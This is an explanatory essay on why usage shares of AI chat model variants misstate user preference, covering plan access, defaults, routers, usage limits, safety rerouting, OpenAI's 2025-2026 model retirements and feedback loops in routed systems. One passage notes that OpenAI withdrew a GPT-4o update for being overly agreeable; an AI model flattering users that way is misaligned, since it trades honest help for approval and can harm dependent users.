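# Measuring user preference for AI model variants when the platform decides which model people get

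## What a usage share measures

Most AI chat services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, offer several model variants, meaning different models or settings within the same service. Usually one variant is quick and meant for everyday questions, while others reason for longer before replying. A variant's usage share is the fraction of users or requests that the company's logs record for it. People cite usage shares when they argue about whether the public likes a model or would miss it. But the company also controls which variants each person can get, under rules that differ between plans and sometimes change from hour to hour. A usage share therefore reflects both the company's rules and users' choices, and no one can separate the two from the share alone.

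### How a platform decides who gets which variant

The coarsest sorting is by subscription plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page current in December 2026, people on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna. More expensive plans include GPT-6 Sol, and only Pro, Business and Enterprise include GPT-6 Pro. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* lists the terms for Fable, the company's strongest generally available family of models. Free users cannot use Fable, Pro subscribers pay for each use on top of their subscription, and Max subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it at no extra charge. So two paying customers with the same preferences can face different prices for the same Fable message.

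A usage share also reflects the default, the variant a user gets without choosing. ChatGPT users whose menu is set to "Latest" move to GPT-6.2 when it reaches their account, while users who explicitly picked GPT-5.6 Sol stay on it. Usage of GPT-6.2 therefore jumps without users having to do anything. Similarly, seven days after Fable 5.2 launches, Anthropic adds it to every Enterprise staff role that already has a Fable model and moves defaults set to an older Fable model to the new one, unless an administrator opts out first. Defaults can also differ between subscribers to the same plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, in October 2026 some Plus and Pro users would see GPT-6.1 Terra in the preset options of ChatGPT Work where others saw GPT-6.1 Sol.

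A model's position in the menu also affects its usage share. A ChatGPT subscriber with access to GPT-6 Pro finds it under "Latest", but the option is hidden while GPT-6.2 is selected. Google says Gemini users have to sign in before they can switch models.

A router is software that decides which variant answers a request. OpenAI built one into GPT-5 in August 2025. It chose a variant based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit cues such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included users' switches between models. Individual subscribers now encounter less routing. On the Plus and Pro plans, the Instant setting does not move complex requests to a slower variant, though ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. In company workspaces, an administrator can redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller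 model, Thinking mini, but OpenAI notes that members can still choose the full-size Thinking model manually if their workspace has it.

Usage limits move people to smaller models partway through the day or week. A subscriber to ChatGPT's $200 plan who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance is automatically switched to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its Medium level. Gemini subscribers who reach their limit can continue with Flash-Lite, the lightest model on the list. Google says Gemini's limits depend on computing used and refresh every five hours up to a weekly cap, and that people reach them sooner with the premium models. In spring 2026 guidance, Google warned that limits could change without notice when capacity ran short, and that people outside the Pro and Ultra plans might be affected first.

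Safety systems also reroute requests. Automated checks screen everything people send to Fable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a request blocked on biological grounds may go to Opus 5, a less capable model, and one blocked for offensive hacking techniques may go to Opus 4.8.

Models also go down, and companies withdraw them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page includes notices that access to Fable 5 had become unavailable and that the company had restored it. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5 Thinking mini as a selectable option in thirty days. The same notice introduced GPT-5.4 mini, which Free and Go users could use through a "Thinking" option. Plus and Pro subscribers couldn't choose it and got it only as a fallback after reaching a limit, so its usage share among them came entirely from OpenAI's rule.

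### Chosen, assigned and answering

Logs often merge three facts about a request: the variant the user chose, the variant the platform assigned, and the variant that wrote the reply. All three could differ under GPT-5's original design. A user might leave the menu on automatic, the router might assign the reasoning model, and the mini version of that model might answer because the user had used up their allowance.

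Anthropic's safety rerouting can make these counts differ widely. After a block, the reply carries a label naming the model that answered, and the menu stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Suppose a user picks Fable at the start of a ten-message conversation, the checks block the third message, and the user never touches the menu again. Fable's share of this conversation is 20% if the analyst counts the replies Fable wrote, 30% if the analyst counts the messages sent while the menu was set to Fable, and 100% if the analyst counts the user's only deliberate choice.

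Outside the company's own app, users may not know when they have been switched to another model. In the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, staff of the coding tool Cursor told a user who suspected such switches that the tool has no separate indicator for them. A Cursor user's complaint about Fable may therefore be about a response from Opus 4.8.

Some logs record the model requested separately from the model that responded. OpenRouter forwards developers' requests to many companies' models and lets a developer list substitutes in order of priority. If a model is down, rate-limited or refuses a request on moderation grounds, OpenRouter tries the next one on the list. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the response includes the name of the model that ran, and the price is based on that model. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard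 for software logs, also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response. It has no field for a router's assignment or for the menu the user had at the time, which an analyst of preferences would most like to know.

### Four quantities that pass for popularity

Usage share counts everyone who uses a variant, for whatever reason. ChatGPT's published figures are usage shares. Usage share is the right measure for planning server capacity and for estimating how many people an immediate shutdown would interrupt. The denominator still needs to be stated, because a share of users can differ from a share of requests. If 1% of users pick a variant and each sends ten times as many messages as other users, the variant gets about 9% of requests.

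The conditional choice share is the fraction of users who choose a variant, among those exposed to both it and its alternatives. A user is exposed to a variant if they could see it, were allowed to use it and could reach it at the moment of choice. A company deciding whether to retire a model needs this number because low usage can mean either that few people could find the model or that people saw it and chose something else.

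A user's preference is the variant they would pick, or rate higher, if the alternatives were equally available. It matters for training a successor because it concerns what people like in the answers themselves. The conditional choice share only roughly approximates preference. For example, a Claude Max subscriber who thinks Fable is better has a good reason not to use it for routine questions, since it uses up the weekly allowance faster than other Claude models, so their choices will understate how much they prefer it.

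Demand is how many people would use a variant at a given price, speed, usage limit and menu position. Setting prices requires an estimate of demand, which no single observation can provide. Until July 19, 2026, Claude's Pro subscribers could use Fable 5 within their weekly allowance; after that, they had to buy credits. Their usage before and after that date gives two points on one demand curve, and neither is the single correct measure of Fable 5's popularity.

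### What the user would have done with the other variant

All four quantities except the first depend on what would have happened if a different variant had handled a request. Suppose someone asks a tax question, the fast variant answers, and the person closes the app. The person might have stayed if the slow variant had answered. Statisticians call the results under the two variants potential outcomes. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives notation for a router that directs requests among large language models (LLMs). X is the request and its context, A is the variant that handled it, and Y is the result of interest, such as a rating. Y(a) is the result that would have followed if variant a had handled the request. Every request has one such value for each variant, but the log contains only the value for the variant that handled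 it.

Comparing the models' average logged results does not show which model is better, because the results can be confounded. Confounding occurs when a common cause affects both which model runs and how satisfied the user is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service gets 500 easy and 500 hard requests. A large model satisfies the user on 96% of the easy requests and 70% of the hard ones, while a small model satisfies the user on 90% and 40%. The router sends 90% of the hard requests and 10% of the easy ones to the large model, and the rest to the small one. The log then shows the large model satisfying 363 of its 500 users (73%) and the small model 425 of 500 (85%). The small model looks better in the log even though it is worse on both kinds of request. If each model had handled all 1,000 requests, the large one would have satisfied 83% of users and the small one 65%. A claim about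 which model is better needs these last two figures, which are averages of potential outcomes, written E[Y(a)].

Logs can substitute for the missing outcomes only under three conditions, which Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, state as assumptions of their method for training routers on past usage. First, the result of one request must not depend on which variants other requests got, which is doubtful when everyone shares the same computing capacity. Second, the recorded features of a request must account for everything that influenced both the assignment and the result. This condition fails if a user picks the slow model because a deadline is near and the log doesn't record the deadline. Frauen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the prompt and logged context are ever enough. Third, every variant must have had some chance of serving every type of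 request, a condition known as overlap. Free users of Claude have no chance of getting Fable, so no amount of their logged data can show how much they would like it.

### Four factors in one number

For a variant that people have to pick for themselves, the usage share breaks down exactly:

usage share = eligible × shown × available × chosen when available

Each factor is a fraction of the people who passed the one before it. Suppose 10% of users may use the variant, 20% of those have it in their menu, it is up 90% of the time, and half of the people who can pick it do. Out of 100,000 users, 10,000 are eligible, 2,000 see the variant, 1,800 can reach it and 900 choose it, so the usage share is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.9%. An executive who reads "0.9% of users" will probably conclude that hardly anyone wants the model, although half of the people who could choose it did. A variant that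 every user could see and reach, and that 0.9% of them picked, would have the same usage share.

The usage share can also change when users' preferences stay the same. If the platform expands access to the variant from 20% to 40% of eligible users, and those who gain access choose it at the same rate as the others did, its usage share doubles from 0.9% to 1.8%.

Marketing researchers have used this kind of arithmetic since the 1970s. In Silk and Urban's ASSESSOR model, which Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Assessor Model for Simulated Test Markets* reproduces, the share of shoppers who try a new product without a free sample depends on how many would try it if everyone knew of it and every shop stocked it, the proportion who will hear of it, and the proportion of shops that will carry it. The model counts trial through free samples separately. Defaults and fallbacks in chat services are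 similar to free samples, because they give people a variant they did not ask for. If usage limits move a further 3% of users onto the variant in the example, its logged share will be 3.9%, but fewer than a quarter of the users counted in that share will have chosen it.

The formula doesn't show that when one variant is unavailable, some of its users switch to another and raise that variant's share. Retailers see the same effect when a product sells out. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (Wang, Jiang and Chen, 2026) studies a vending machine whose owner counts the stock only when refilling it. It uses a standard choice model in which each option has an attraction score, and a customer's chance of picking an option is its score divided by the total for everything available, including leaving without buying. Suppose a strong variant scores 3, a lighter one 1 and leaving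 1. The lighter variant gets 20% of users when both are available and 50% when the strong one is down. If the strong one is down for a tenth of the month, the lighter variant's monthly share rises to 23%, even though users don't like it any more than before. (The model assumes that displaced users spread themselves in proportion to the scores, which may overstate the lighter variant's gain if people who want long reasoning would rather leave.) Correcting for this requires knowing when each option was unavailable, which a final stock count doesn't show. In the paper's small example, with three products and eight customers, 1,680 different sequences of purchases fit the same final count.

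The last factor, the half who choose the variant when they can, describes only the people who had that choice. Research on recommender systems has faced the same limit. Users never see many of the items they don't click, so *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) proposed a model that separately estimates whether a user saw an item and whether they then clicked on it. Many such models calculate the probability of a click as the probability of exposure times the probability that the item suits the user. Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System*, showed that this works only if, given the recorded features, whether an item suits the user is independent of whether it was shown. They consider this rarely true in practice.

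People who pay for a higher plan and hunt through a submenu are probably keener on the variant than the average user, so their choices are unlikely to represent everyone's. In the example, 1.8% of users had a real choice, and the log doesn't show how the other 98.2% would have chosen. If none of them would pick the variant, 0.9% of all users want it; if one in twenty would, 5.8% do; and if all of them would, 99.1% do. Propensity weighting, the usual statistical correction, cannot narrow that range, because these users had no chance of getting the variant.

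## The ChatGPT record, 2025 to 2026

ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a platform changing who could use which variant and then citing usage figures. Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI introduced a router, removed it in stages, and withdrew several models that some users wanted to keep. Most of the figures it released were single sentences in posts. Interpreting them requires working out whom OpenAI counted, out of what total, and which other models those people could have picked.

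### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described it as a unified system, open to all users, that decides when to reply quickly and when to think longer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it became the default for all logged-in users. Only people on paid plans could pick GPT-5 or GPT-5 Thinking from a menu. OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the everyday model, and o3, an earlier reasoning model.

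Many users were angry. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some whose workflows had broken, some who suspected the router of sending their questions to cheaper models, and some who had grown attached to the manner of GPT-4o or o3. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, focused on the router.

It is hard to tell from the complaints what people disliked, because so much changed within a few days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the "autoswitcher" (the router) was down for much of launch day. That may have made GPT-5 look less capable than it was, as 9to5Mac (2025) reported. The rollout was also uneven, and a day after the launch 9to5Mac's writer had GPT-5 on an iPhone while the Mac and web versions of ChatGPT still ran GPT-4o. OpenAI had also sharply cut paying customers' quota of reasoning requests, according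 to the technology news site The Decoder. A complaint from August 8 could therefore be about GPT-5's answers, the broken router, the smaller quota or the loss of a favourite model.

After requests from paying customers, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI also raised the reasoning quota and let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Free users had to subscribe to get GPT-4o back, so every later figure for it measures demand at the price of a subscription.

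### Reasoning use rises from under 1% to 7%

On August 10, three days after the launch, Altman posted that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the cheaper of the two main paid plans. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who reproduced the post, took it as a sign that few people had used the old menu to move up from GPT-4o.

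The percentages are the share of people who used a reasoning model on a given day, presumably out of all users on each plan. Before the launch, users generally had to ask for a reasoning model to get one. Afterwards the router could supply one unasked, and Altman did not say how many of the 7% had asked. News coverage sometimes missed the difference between asking for a reasoning model and being given one. LatestLY, for example, reported a rise in users "choosing" reasoning models, where Altman had written "using".

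Counting daily users also makes a small amount of routing look large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each free user sends five messages a day and the router sends a random 1.4% of messages to the reasoning model. The chance that a user gets at least one reasoned reply that day is 1 − 0.986⁵, or about 7%. About 7% of users would then count as using a reasoning model, although none of them chose it and 98.6% of messages went to the fast model.

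The 7% for Plus users before the launch may be the most informative of Altman's four numbers. These paying customers chose from a menu of models, so the figure is fairly close to a conditional choice share, though usage limits and a cluttered menu probably lowered it. The later 24% combines users' choices with automatic routing, in a week when curiosity about the new product peaked and OpenAI was changing the limits.

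Willison's inference about the old menu is reasonable, since hardly any free users can have been picking reasoning models if under 1% used them. That doesn't show the rest would have turned them down. According to The Decoder, which cites no survey, most users don't know that models with different capabilities exist. If that is right, the figure of under 1% partly reflects how many people had noticed they had a choice.

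### Rerouting sensitive conversations

In late September 2025, OpenAI began to override some of paying users' model choices. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the change in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them. The switching was temporary and happened message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Turley opened the statement by acknowledging strong reactions to GPT-4o's responses.

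On October 3 OpenAI changed the router to send the sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant, the fast variant, if the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. Someone who had picked GPT-4o and wrote about a panic attack could therefore get a reply from a different model. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better and said it now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these conversations.

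Because of these diversions, a count of the replies GPT-4o wrote would understate how often people had chosen it, as with Fable's blocked messages. The diversions also made GPT-4o less attractive to the people who wanted it most. Platformer quoted one user who credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression, and conversations of that kind were the most likely to trigger a switch. By early 2026, people who still chose GPT-4o were choosing a service in which it no longer handled some of those conversations. OpenAI had a safety reason for the diversions, but they made later usage a weaker measure of how much people had liked the original service.

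The early version of the system also added to the count of reasoning users. Until October 3, a distressed person who had picked a fast model could appear in the logs as having used a reasoning model that day.

### OpenAI removes the router for free users

On December 11, 2025, when it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped automatically switching people on the Free and Go plans to reasoning. They got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking from a menu of tools. OpenAI said in the release notes that it wanted "to maximize choice".

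*OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, an article in The Decoder, relays a fuller explanation that WIRED obtained. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had hurt ChatGPT's number of daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer a complex question. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The company kept the router for Plus and Pro users and said it might bring it back for free users once the technology improved. The rollback affected hundreds of millions of people.

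If the source is right, the usage share of reasoning models rose because the router assigned them to people, while users' liking for them fell and some of those people came back less often. Altman's 7% is then compatible with the fall in daily users, and reading it as growing enthusiasm would have been a serious mistake.

The evidence for the fall is thin, though. The source is anonymous, and there is no public information on how large the loss was or how OpenAI measured it. If the company compared accounts that had the router with randomly chosen accounts that didn't, the result would be strong evidence about the router. If it compared the autumn with the summer, other changes over those months could explain the fall.

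Daily active users also measures demand at a given speed, so it cannot show which answers people think are better. Someone who closes the app after waiting two minutes has never read the slow model's answer. They might prefer that answer if it arrived as quickly as the fast one, or they might want it for a tax question but not for a recipe.

The Decoder also points out that reasoning replies cost OpenAI more. The company therefore had a motive to remove the router whether or not users liked it, so the removal is weak evidence of what they wanted. The rate at which free users used reasoning after the removal would be more useful, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it. If the rate fell back below 1% once they had to ask for reasoning, the router had produced almost all of the 7%. If it settled at, say, 4%, many people had tried reasoning because of the router and decided they wanted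 it.

On January 10, 2026, OpenAI also shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2's Standard and Light settings for paying users, again citing their preferences, this time an observation that "users prefer faster responses". The same update shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on February 4. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking than before under the same menu label. January usage logs for Extended therefore mix two different thinking times.

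In March 2026 OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings panel, and on September 14 it ended the feature for Plus and Pro as well. That was 13 months after it presented the router as the way ChatGPT would work.

### "Only 0.1% of users"

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that feedback from the previous August had led to better personalities and more controls for warmth and tone in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also said that most usage had already moved to GPT-5.2, and that "only 0.1% of users" still picked GPT-4o each day.

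The shift in usage to GPT-5.2 reflects OpenAI's decisions at least as much as its users'. GPT-5.2 Instant had been the default for free users since December, so their usage moved when OpenAI changed the default. The 0.1% figure does reflect users' choices, because a person had to select GPT-4o. But in January 2026 only paying subscribers could use the menu of models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If "users" means everyone on ChatGPT, the 0.1% is a share of a total that includes many people who could not have chosen GPT-4o.

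OpenAI didn't say how many users the 0.1% was a share of, and journalists' estimates of the number of people differed widely. Fortune (2026) put it at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. An unsigned web article, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App*, put it at roughly 800,000, which implies a total of 800 million, perhaps ChatGPT's weekly users. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* treated the 0.1% as a share of daily users, though OpenAI had not written "daily users".

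The percentage of people who choose a model depends on whether the total is weekly or daily users, and so does the number of people a given percentage represents. Suppose 800,000 people choose GPT-4o on a given day, 800 million use ChatGPT that week, and 400 million use it that day. GPT-4o's share is then 0.1% of weekly users or 0.2% of that day's users.

"Each day" is also ambiguous. It could mean that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a typical day, or that 0.1% chose it every day, which is closer to Fortune's paraphrase. The second reading leaves out everyone who used it only occasionally, and even the first misses those who didn't use it that day. If people who liked GPT-4o used it two days a week on average, 100,000 of them on a typical day would mean 350,000 over the week, all of whom would notice its removal.

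To find the rate among people who had the choice, let N be the number of users and s the share who pay. The number choosing GPT-4o is 0.001 × N, and the number who could choose it is s × N. Dividing one by the other gives

rate among those allowed to choose = 0.1% / s

OpenAI's post does not give s, the share of users who pay. The rate among paying users was 2% if s was 5%, 1% if s was 10%, and 3.3% if s was 3%. The value of s has to cover the same users as OpenAI's total. Subscribers probably open ChatGPT more often than free users do, so they would be a larger share of daily users than of monthly users, and using the daily share would give a lower rate. The rate among people with a real choice would be higher if some paying plans did not include GPT-4o, or if some subscribers didn't know it was still available. With s at 5% and half of subscribers aware of the option, it would be 4%.

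This arithmetic doesn't measure what free users wanted, and it doesn't cover people who used GPT-4o by other routes. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o until April 3, 2026 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. According to OpenAI, those would then move automatically to newer models. Someone who used a custom GPT every day might have depended on GPT-4o without ever selecting it, and it isn't clear whether the 0.1% includes such people.

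### The case for OpenAI's reading

Even after these corrections, the number is small. If 5% of users paid, about 2% of paying users selected GPT-4o on an ordinary day in January. Most of the rest had probably heard of it, since it had been the everyday model until August and its removal had been in the news. They could have selected it in a few clicks at no extra charge.

The paywall may make GPT-4o look more popular than it was. Free users who missed it badly had a reason to subscribe, so its admirers are probably over-represented among subscribers, and 2% would then overstate the share of free users who would have picked it. Some admirers surely couldn't afford to subscribe, though, which would bias the figure the other way. If people left GPT-4o because they preferred GPT-5.2, that is the result OpenAI said its improvements were meant to produce.

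It is unclear whether 2% is low enough to justify retiring a model. Before GPT-5, 7% of Plus users used a reasoning model on a given day, and nobody concluded that reasoning models were unwanted. The 2% rate is less than a third of that, but it isn't negligible for an old model that OpenAI had stopped promoting. Counting users also gives the same weight to someone who opened GPT-4o out of habit as to someone who had come to rely on it, like those who posted and petitioned to keep it.

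OpenAI had reasons to retire GPT-4o that were unrelated to demand. It said that retiring old models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use, which is plausible even when an old model has loyal users, because each extra model takes computing capacity and staff time. OpenAI had also withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being overly agreeable, and the rerouting of emotional conversations that autumn suggests continuing concern. If OpenAI believed that GPT-4o was bad for some of its most devoted users, their devotion would have been a reason to withdraw it. The January post did not mention agreeableness. It justified the retirement by replacement features and low usage, so the public argument relied on a usage percentage that was weak evidence.

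OpenAI used similar wording again in May 2026, when it announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 as older models with "limited usage". This time it gave no percentage. It noted in the same paragraph that the models were available only to paid users, through the model settings. Those restrictions would limit usage whatever people thought of the models.

Each retirement also raises the usage share of the replacement models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. Any before-and-after comparison of usage would make those models look successful, even though the transferred users had not chosen them.

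### The retirement of GPT-5.6

The latest dispute began in November 2026. OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6 on December 23 and is making GPT-6.2 Sol the default, according to the Spanish news site Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). TechRadar's Alex Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of the old model consider the new one inferior. OpenAI does not appear to have published any figure for GPT-5.6's use, not even a loose one like the 0.1%.

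A single usage share for GPT-5.6 would mean little, because the name covers two variants that reached people in different ways. In August 2026 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for thinking time. It made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for Free and Go users, who could use a Think button but could not choose the model. In a hypothetical service with 1,000 users, 950 use Luna by default, and five of the 50 subscribers who can select Sol have done so. GPT-5.6 then has a usage share of 95.5%, Sol has 0.5%, and Sol's share among the people who could select it is 10%. An announcement could accurately cite any of the three. Subscribers who are switched to GPT-5.6 after using up their GPT-6 Pro allowance would complicate the count further.

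OpenAI has better data for this retirement than it had for GPT-4o's. The number of subscribers who stayed on GPT-5.6 Sol because they had explicitly picked it is a poor measure of preference between the two models, though it is easy to count. Some of them picked it before GPT-6.2 existed and may not have opened the menu since. A better measure would count the subscribers whom the "Latest" setting moved to GPT-6.2, and who used it for a while and then went back to GPT-5.6 Sol while both were on offer. Dividing that count by the number of subscribers who were moved and could have gone back would give something close to a conditional choice share.

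## Theory of feedback loops in routed systems

GPT-5's router kept learning after launch, and at least some of its data came from its own traffic. That creates a feedback loop, in which a system learns from data that its own earlier decisions selected. Because the log holds a result only for the variant that answered, the router's next decisions rest on a one-sided record, and so do any figures on how much users like each variant. The record can go badly wrong even if users' tastes never change. (Users may also change in response to the router, which is a separate problem.)

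### The GPT-5 router's training signals

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, lists three signals that OpenAI used to train the router: users' switches between models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness. These signals differ in how much they reveal about the variant the router did not choose.

When a user switches variants and asks the same question again, the switch gives evidence about both. But free users could not provide this evidence at launch because they had no menu of models. The evidence is also lopsided, because users who get a poor quick answer have a reason to try the slow variant, while users who wait a minute for an answer can't tell whether the fast variant could have given it in seconds.

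Preference rates would cover the variant the router passed over if OpenAI showed people two answers to the same question, but not if it collected ratings of single answers. Correctness is the easiest signal to collect without selection by the router, because a company can run every variant on questions with known answers, though this works better for arithmetic and coding than for advice. OpenAI did not explain in the card how it gathered any of the three signals, or whether the router ever picked a variant at random, so outsiders can't tell how strong the feedback loop was.

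### Three successes out of ten

Suppose variants A and B each satisfy 60% of users. The router tries each on ten requests, then sends every later request to the one with the higher average so far, a rule that researchers call greedy. A satisfies six of its first ten users, while B, by chance, satisfies only three. A variant with a 60% satisfaction rate will satisfy three or fewer of ten users about 5% of the time.

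The router now picks A every time. A's average settles near 60%, and B's stays at 30% because nobody gets B. The router would go back to B only if A's average fell to 30%, which has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of ever happening. After 100,000 requests, the log holds 99,990 results for A and the same ten for B.

More traffic narrows the estimate of A's rate to within about 0.3 percentage points but doesn't help with B, whose 95% confidence interval still runs from 7% to 65%. B could therefore be as good as A, but an executive who compares only the two averages will think B is half as good, and B's usage share of 0.01% will seem to confirm it.

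No user is worse off in this example, since A is as good as B, but the record makes B look worse than it is and could lead the company to retire it. If B satisfied 70% of users, it would have only about a 1% chance of starting with three or fewer satisfied users out of ten, but such a start would leave roughly 10,000 more people dissatisfied over the 100,000 requests. B can also get stuck after a less extreme start. With A settled near 60%, five or fewer satisfied users out of ten can be enough, and a variant that satisfies 60% of users has a 37% chance of such a start.

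Confounding can also make a router drop a useful variant, even without bad luck. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example in which a cheap model answers first and an expensive one takes over only when a checker rejects the answer. The cheap model gets the easy half of the requests right and the hard half wrong. The expensive model sees only the hard half and gets 20% of it right, so the logged accuracy is 20% for the expensive model and 100% for the cheap model's accepted answers. If the company retrained its router on those averages and dropped the expensive model, overall accuracy would fall from 60% to 50%.

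### When a greedy router stays stuck

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when a greedy learner can get stuck forever. It can happen when the learner considers a decoy possible. A decoy is a false account of the options that is correct about the option it makes look best. Suppose A satisfies 60% of users and B satisfies 70%. The false account "A satisfies 60% and B 30%" makes A look best and is correct about A, so no amount of data on A can refute it. If the learner considers such an account possible, there is some chance, perhaps a very small one, that it will pick the wrong option permanently.

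There is no decoy if the learner has enough information about how the options are related. For example, a router given the fact that the two satisfaction rates add up to 130% could work out B's 70% from A's 60%. Companies rarely know anything like that about a new model, so varied requests are a more realistic source of help. If B still looks best for coding questions, the router will keep sending it those, and the results can correct the router's estimate of B on other questions. Slivkins and colleagues found that this can be enough for a greedy learner to succeed when requests are diverse and a simple linear formula links their features to the result. Under looser assumptions, greedy learners fail in almost all cases.

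A company launches a given router once, so it may get a bad result even if the learning method performs well on average. In a small example in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), a greedy learner makes no mistakes after its first trials in 81% of runs, but in at least 1% of runs it never finds the better option.

### Why logged averages lean low

An unlucky start distorts a variant's average for longer than a lucky one. If B had satisfied nine of its first ten users, the router would have sent it more requests and its average would have drifted down towards 60%. After a start of three out of ten, the router sends B no more requests, so its average stays too low. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that averages from this kind of data are too low in expectation for every option, including the best one.

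Their smallest example has three requests. The router tries A and B once each, then gives the third request to the one that did better, or to A if they tied. Suppose again that each satisfies 60%. The router gives B the third request only when A failed and B succeeded, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In that case A's average stays at 0, whereas another try would have raised it to 30% on average. A's expected average is therefore 0.24 × 30 = 7.2 percentage points too low, at 52.8%. B's average in the same case falls from 100% to 80% on average after the third request, so its expected average is 0.24 × 20 = 4.8 points too low.

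Exploration, or deliberately trying options that don't currently look best, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Routing is an example of a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees a request, picks an option and gets feedback only on that option. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) lists the standard methods. An epsilon-greedy learner picks at random a small fraction of the time, an upper-confidence-bound learner adds a bonus to the scores of options it has tried less, and Thompson sampling picks each option with roughly the probability that it is the best. Nie and colleagues showed that the downward bias occurs with all three. In their simulations, the upper-confidence-bound method soon gave an accurate average for the best option, but its averages for the others could stay too low.

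### Simulated recommenders

Researchers studying recommender systems, which suggest films or products, encountered this problem before chat services had routers. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user consumed one item. Four of the six recommenders were realistic, ranking items by popularity, content, friends' choices, or patterns in everyone's past use. Of the other two, one recommended items at random and one used everyone's true tastes.

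Chaney and colleagues compared two training schedules. In one, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it retrained every round for 90 rounds on all the data so far, including choices its own suggestions had influenced. They measured how much more the items consumed by similar users overlapped than they would under the ideal recommender. After a single training, the excess overlap was mild and faded. With repeated retraining, it kept growing for every recommender except the random one, with no matching gain for users. The users who did worst generally had the most excess overlap.

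Since tastes were fixed, the convergence came entirely from the recommenders. An analyst with only the logs might have concluded that people's tastes were becoming more alike, and could make the same mistake with a rising usage share under a router. Chaney and colleagues also warned that tests on such logs favour recommenders similar to the one that produced them, which is a problem for any company that tests a new router on the old router's data. The size of their effect probably doesn't carry over to chat, though, because their users never consumed an item twice, while chat users return to the same few variants.

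Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modeled a stronger loop, in which a user's interest in an item rises after a click and falls if the user ignores it. They simulated five recommenders that each showed five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. All but the random one soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure. The two that explored narrowed more slowly than one that knew the user's current interests exactly. The best remedies they found were continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items. Because interests change in this model, it can't show that a router would cause such narrowing among users with fixed tastes, and Chaney and colleagues' simulation is the closer precedent.

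### Tests on language model routers

*RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on chat models. Li and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on tens of thousands of tasks, had another model grade every answer, and stored the results. Each router under test then saw only the result of the model it had picked. In one set-up, the routers retrained over five rounds on data selected by their own earlier picks. Most barely improved. BaRP, a router whose training method leads it to explore, rose from 0.294 to 0.320 on a score that rewards answers for being both correct and fast, with a maximum of 1. Li and colleagues concluded that the variety of observations matters more than their number.

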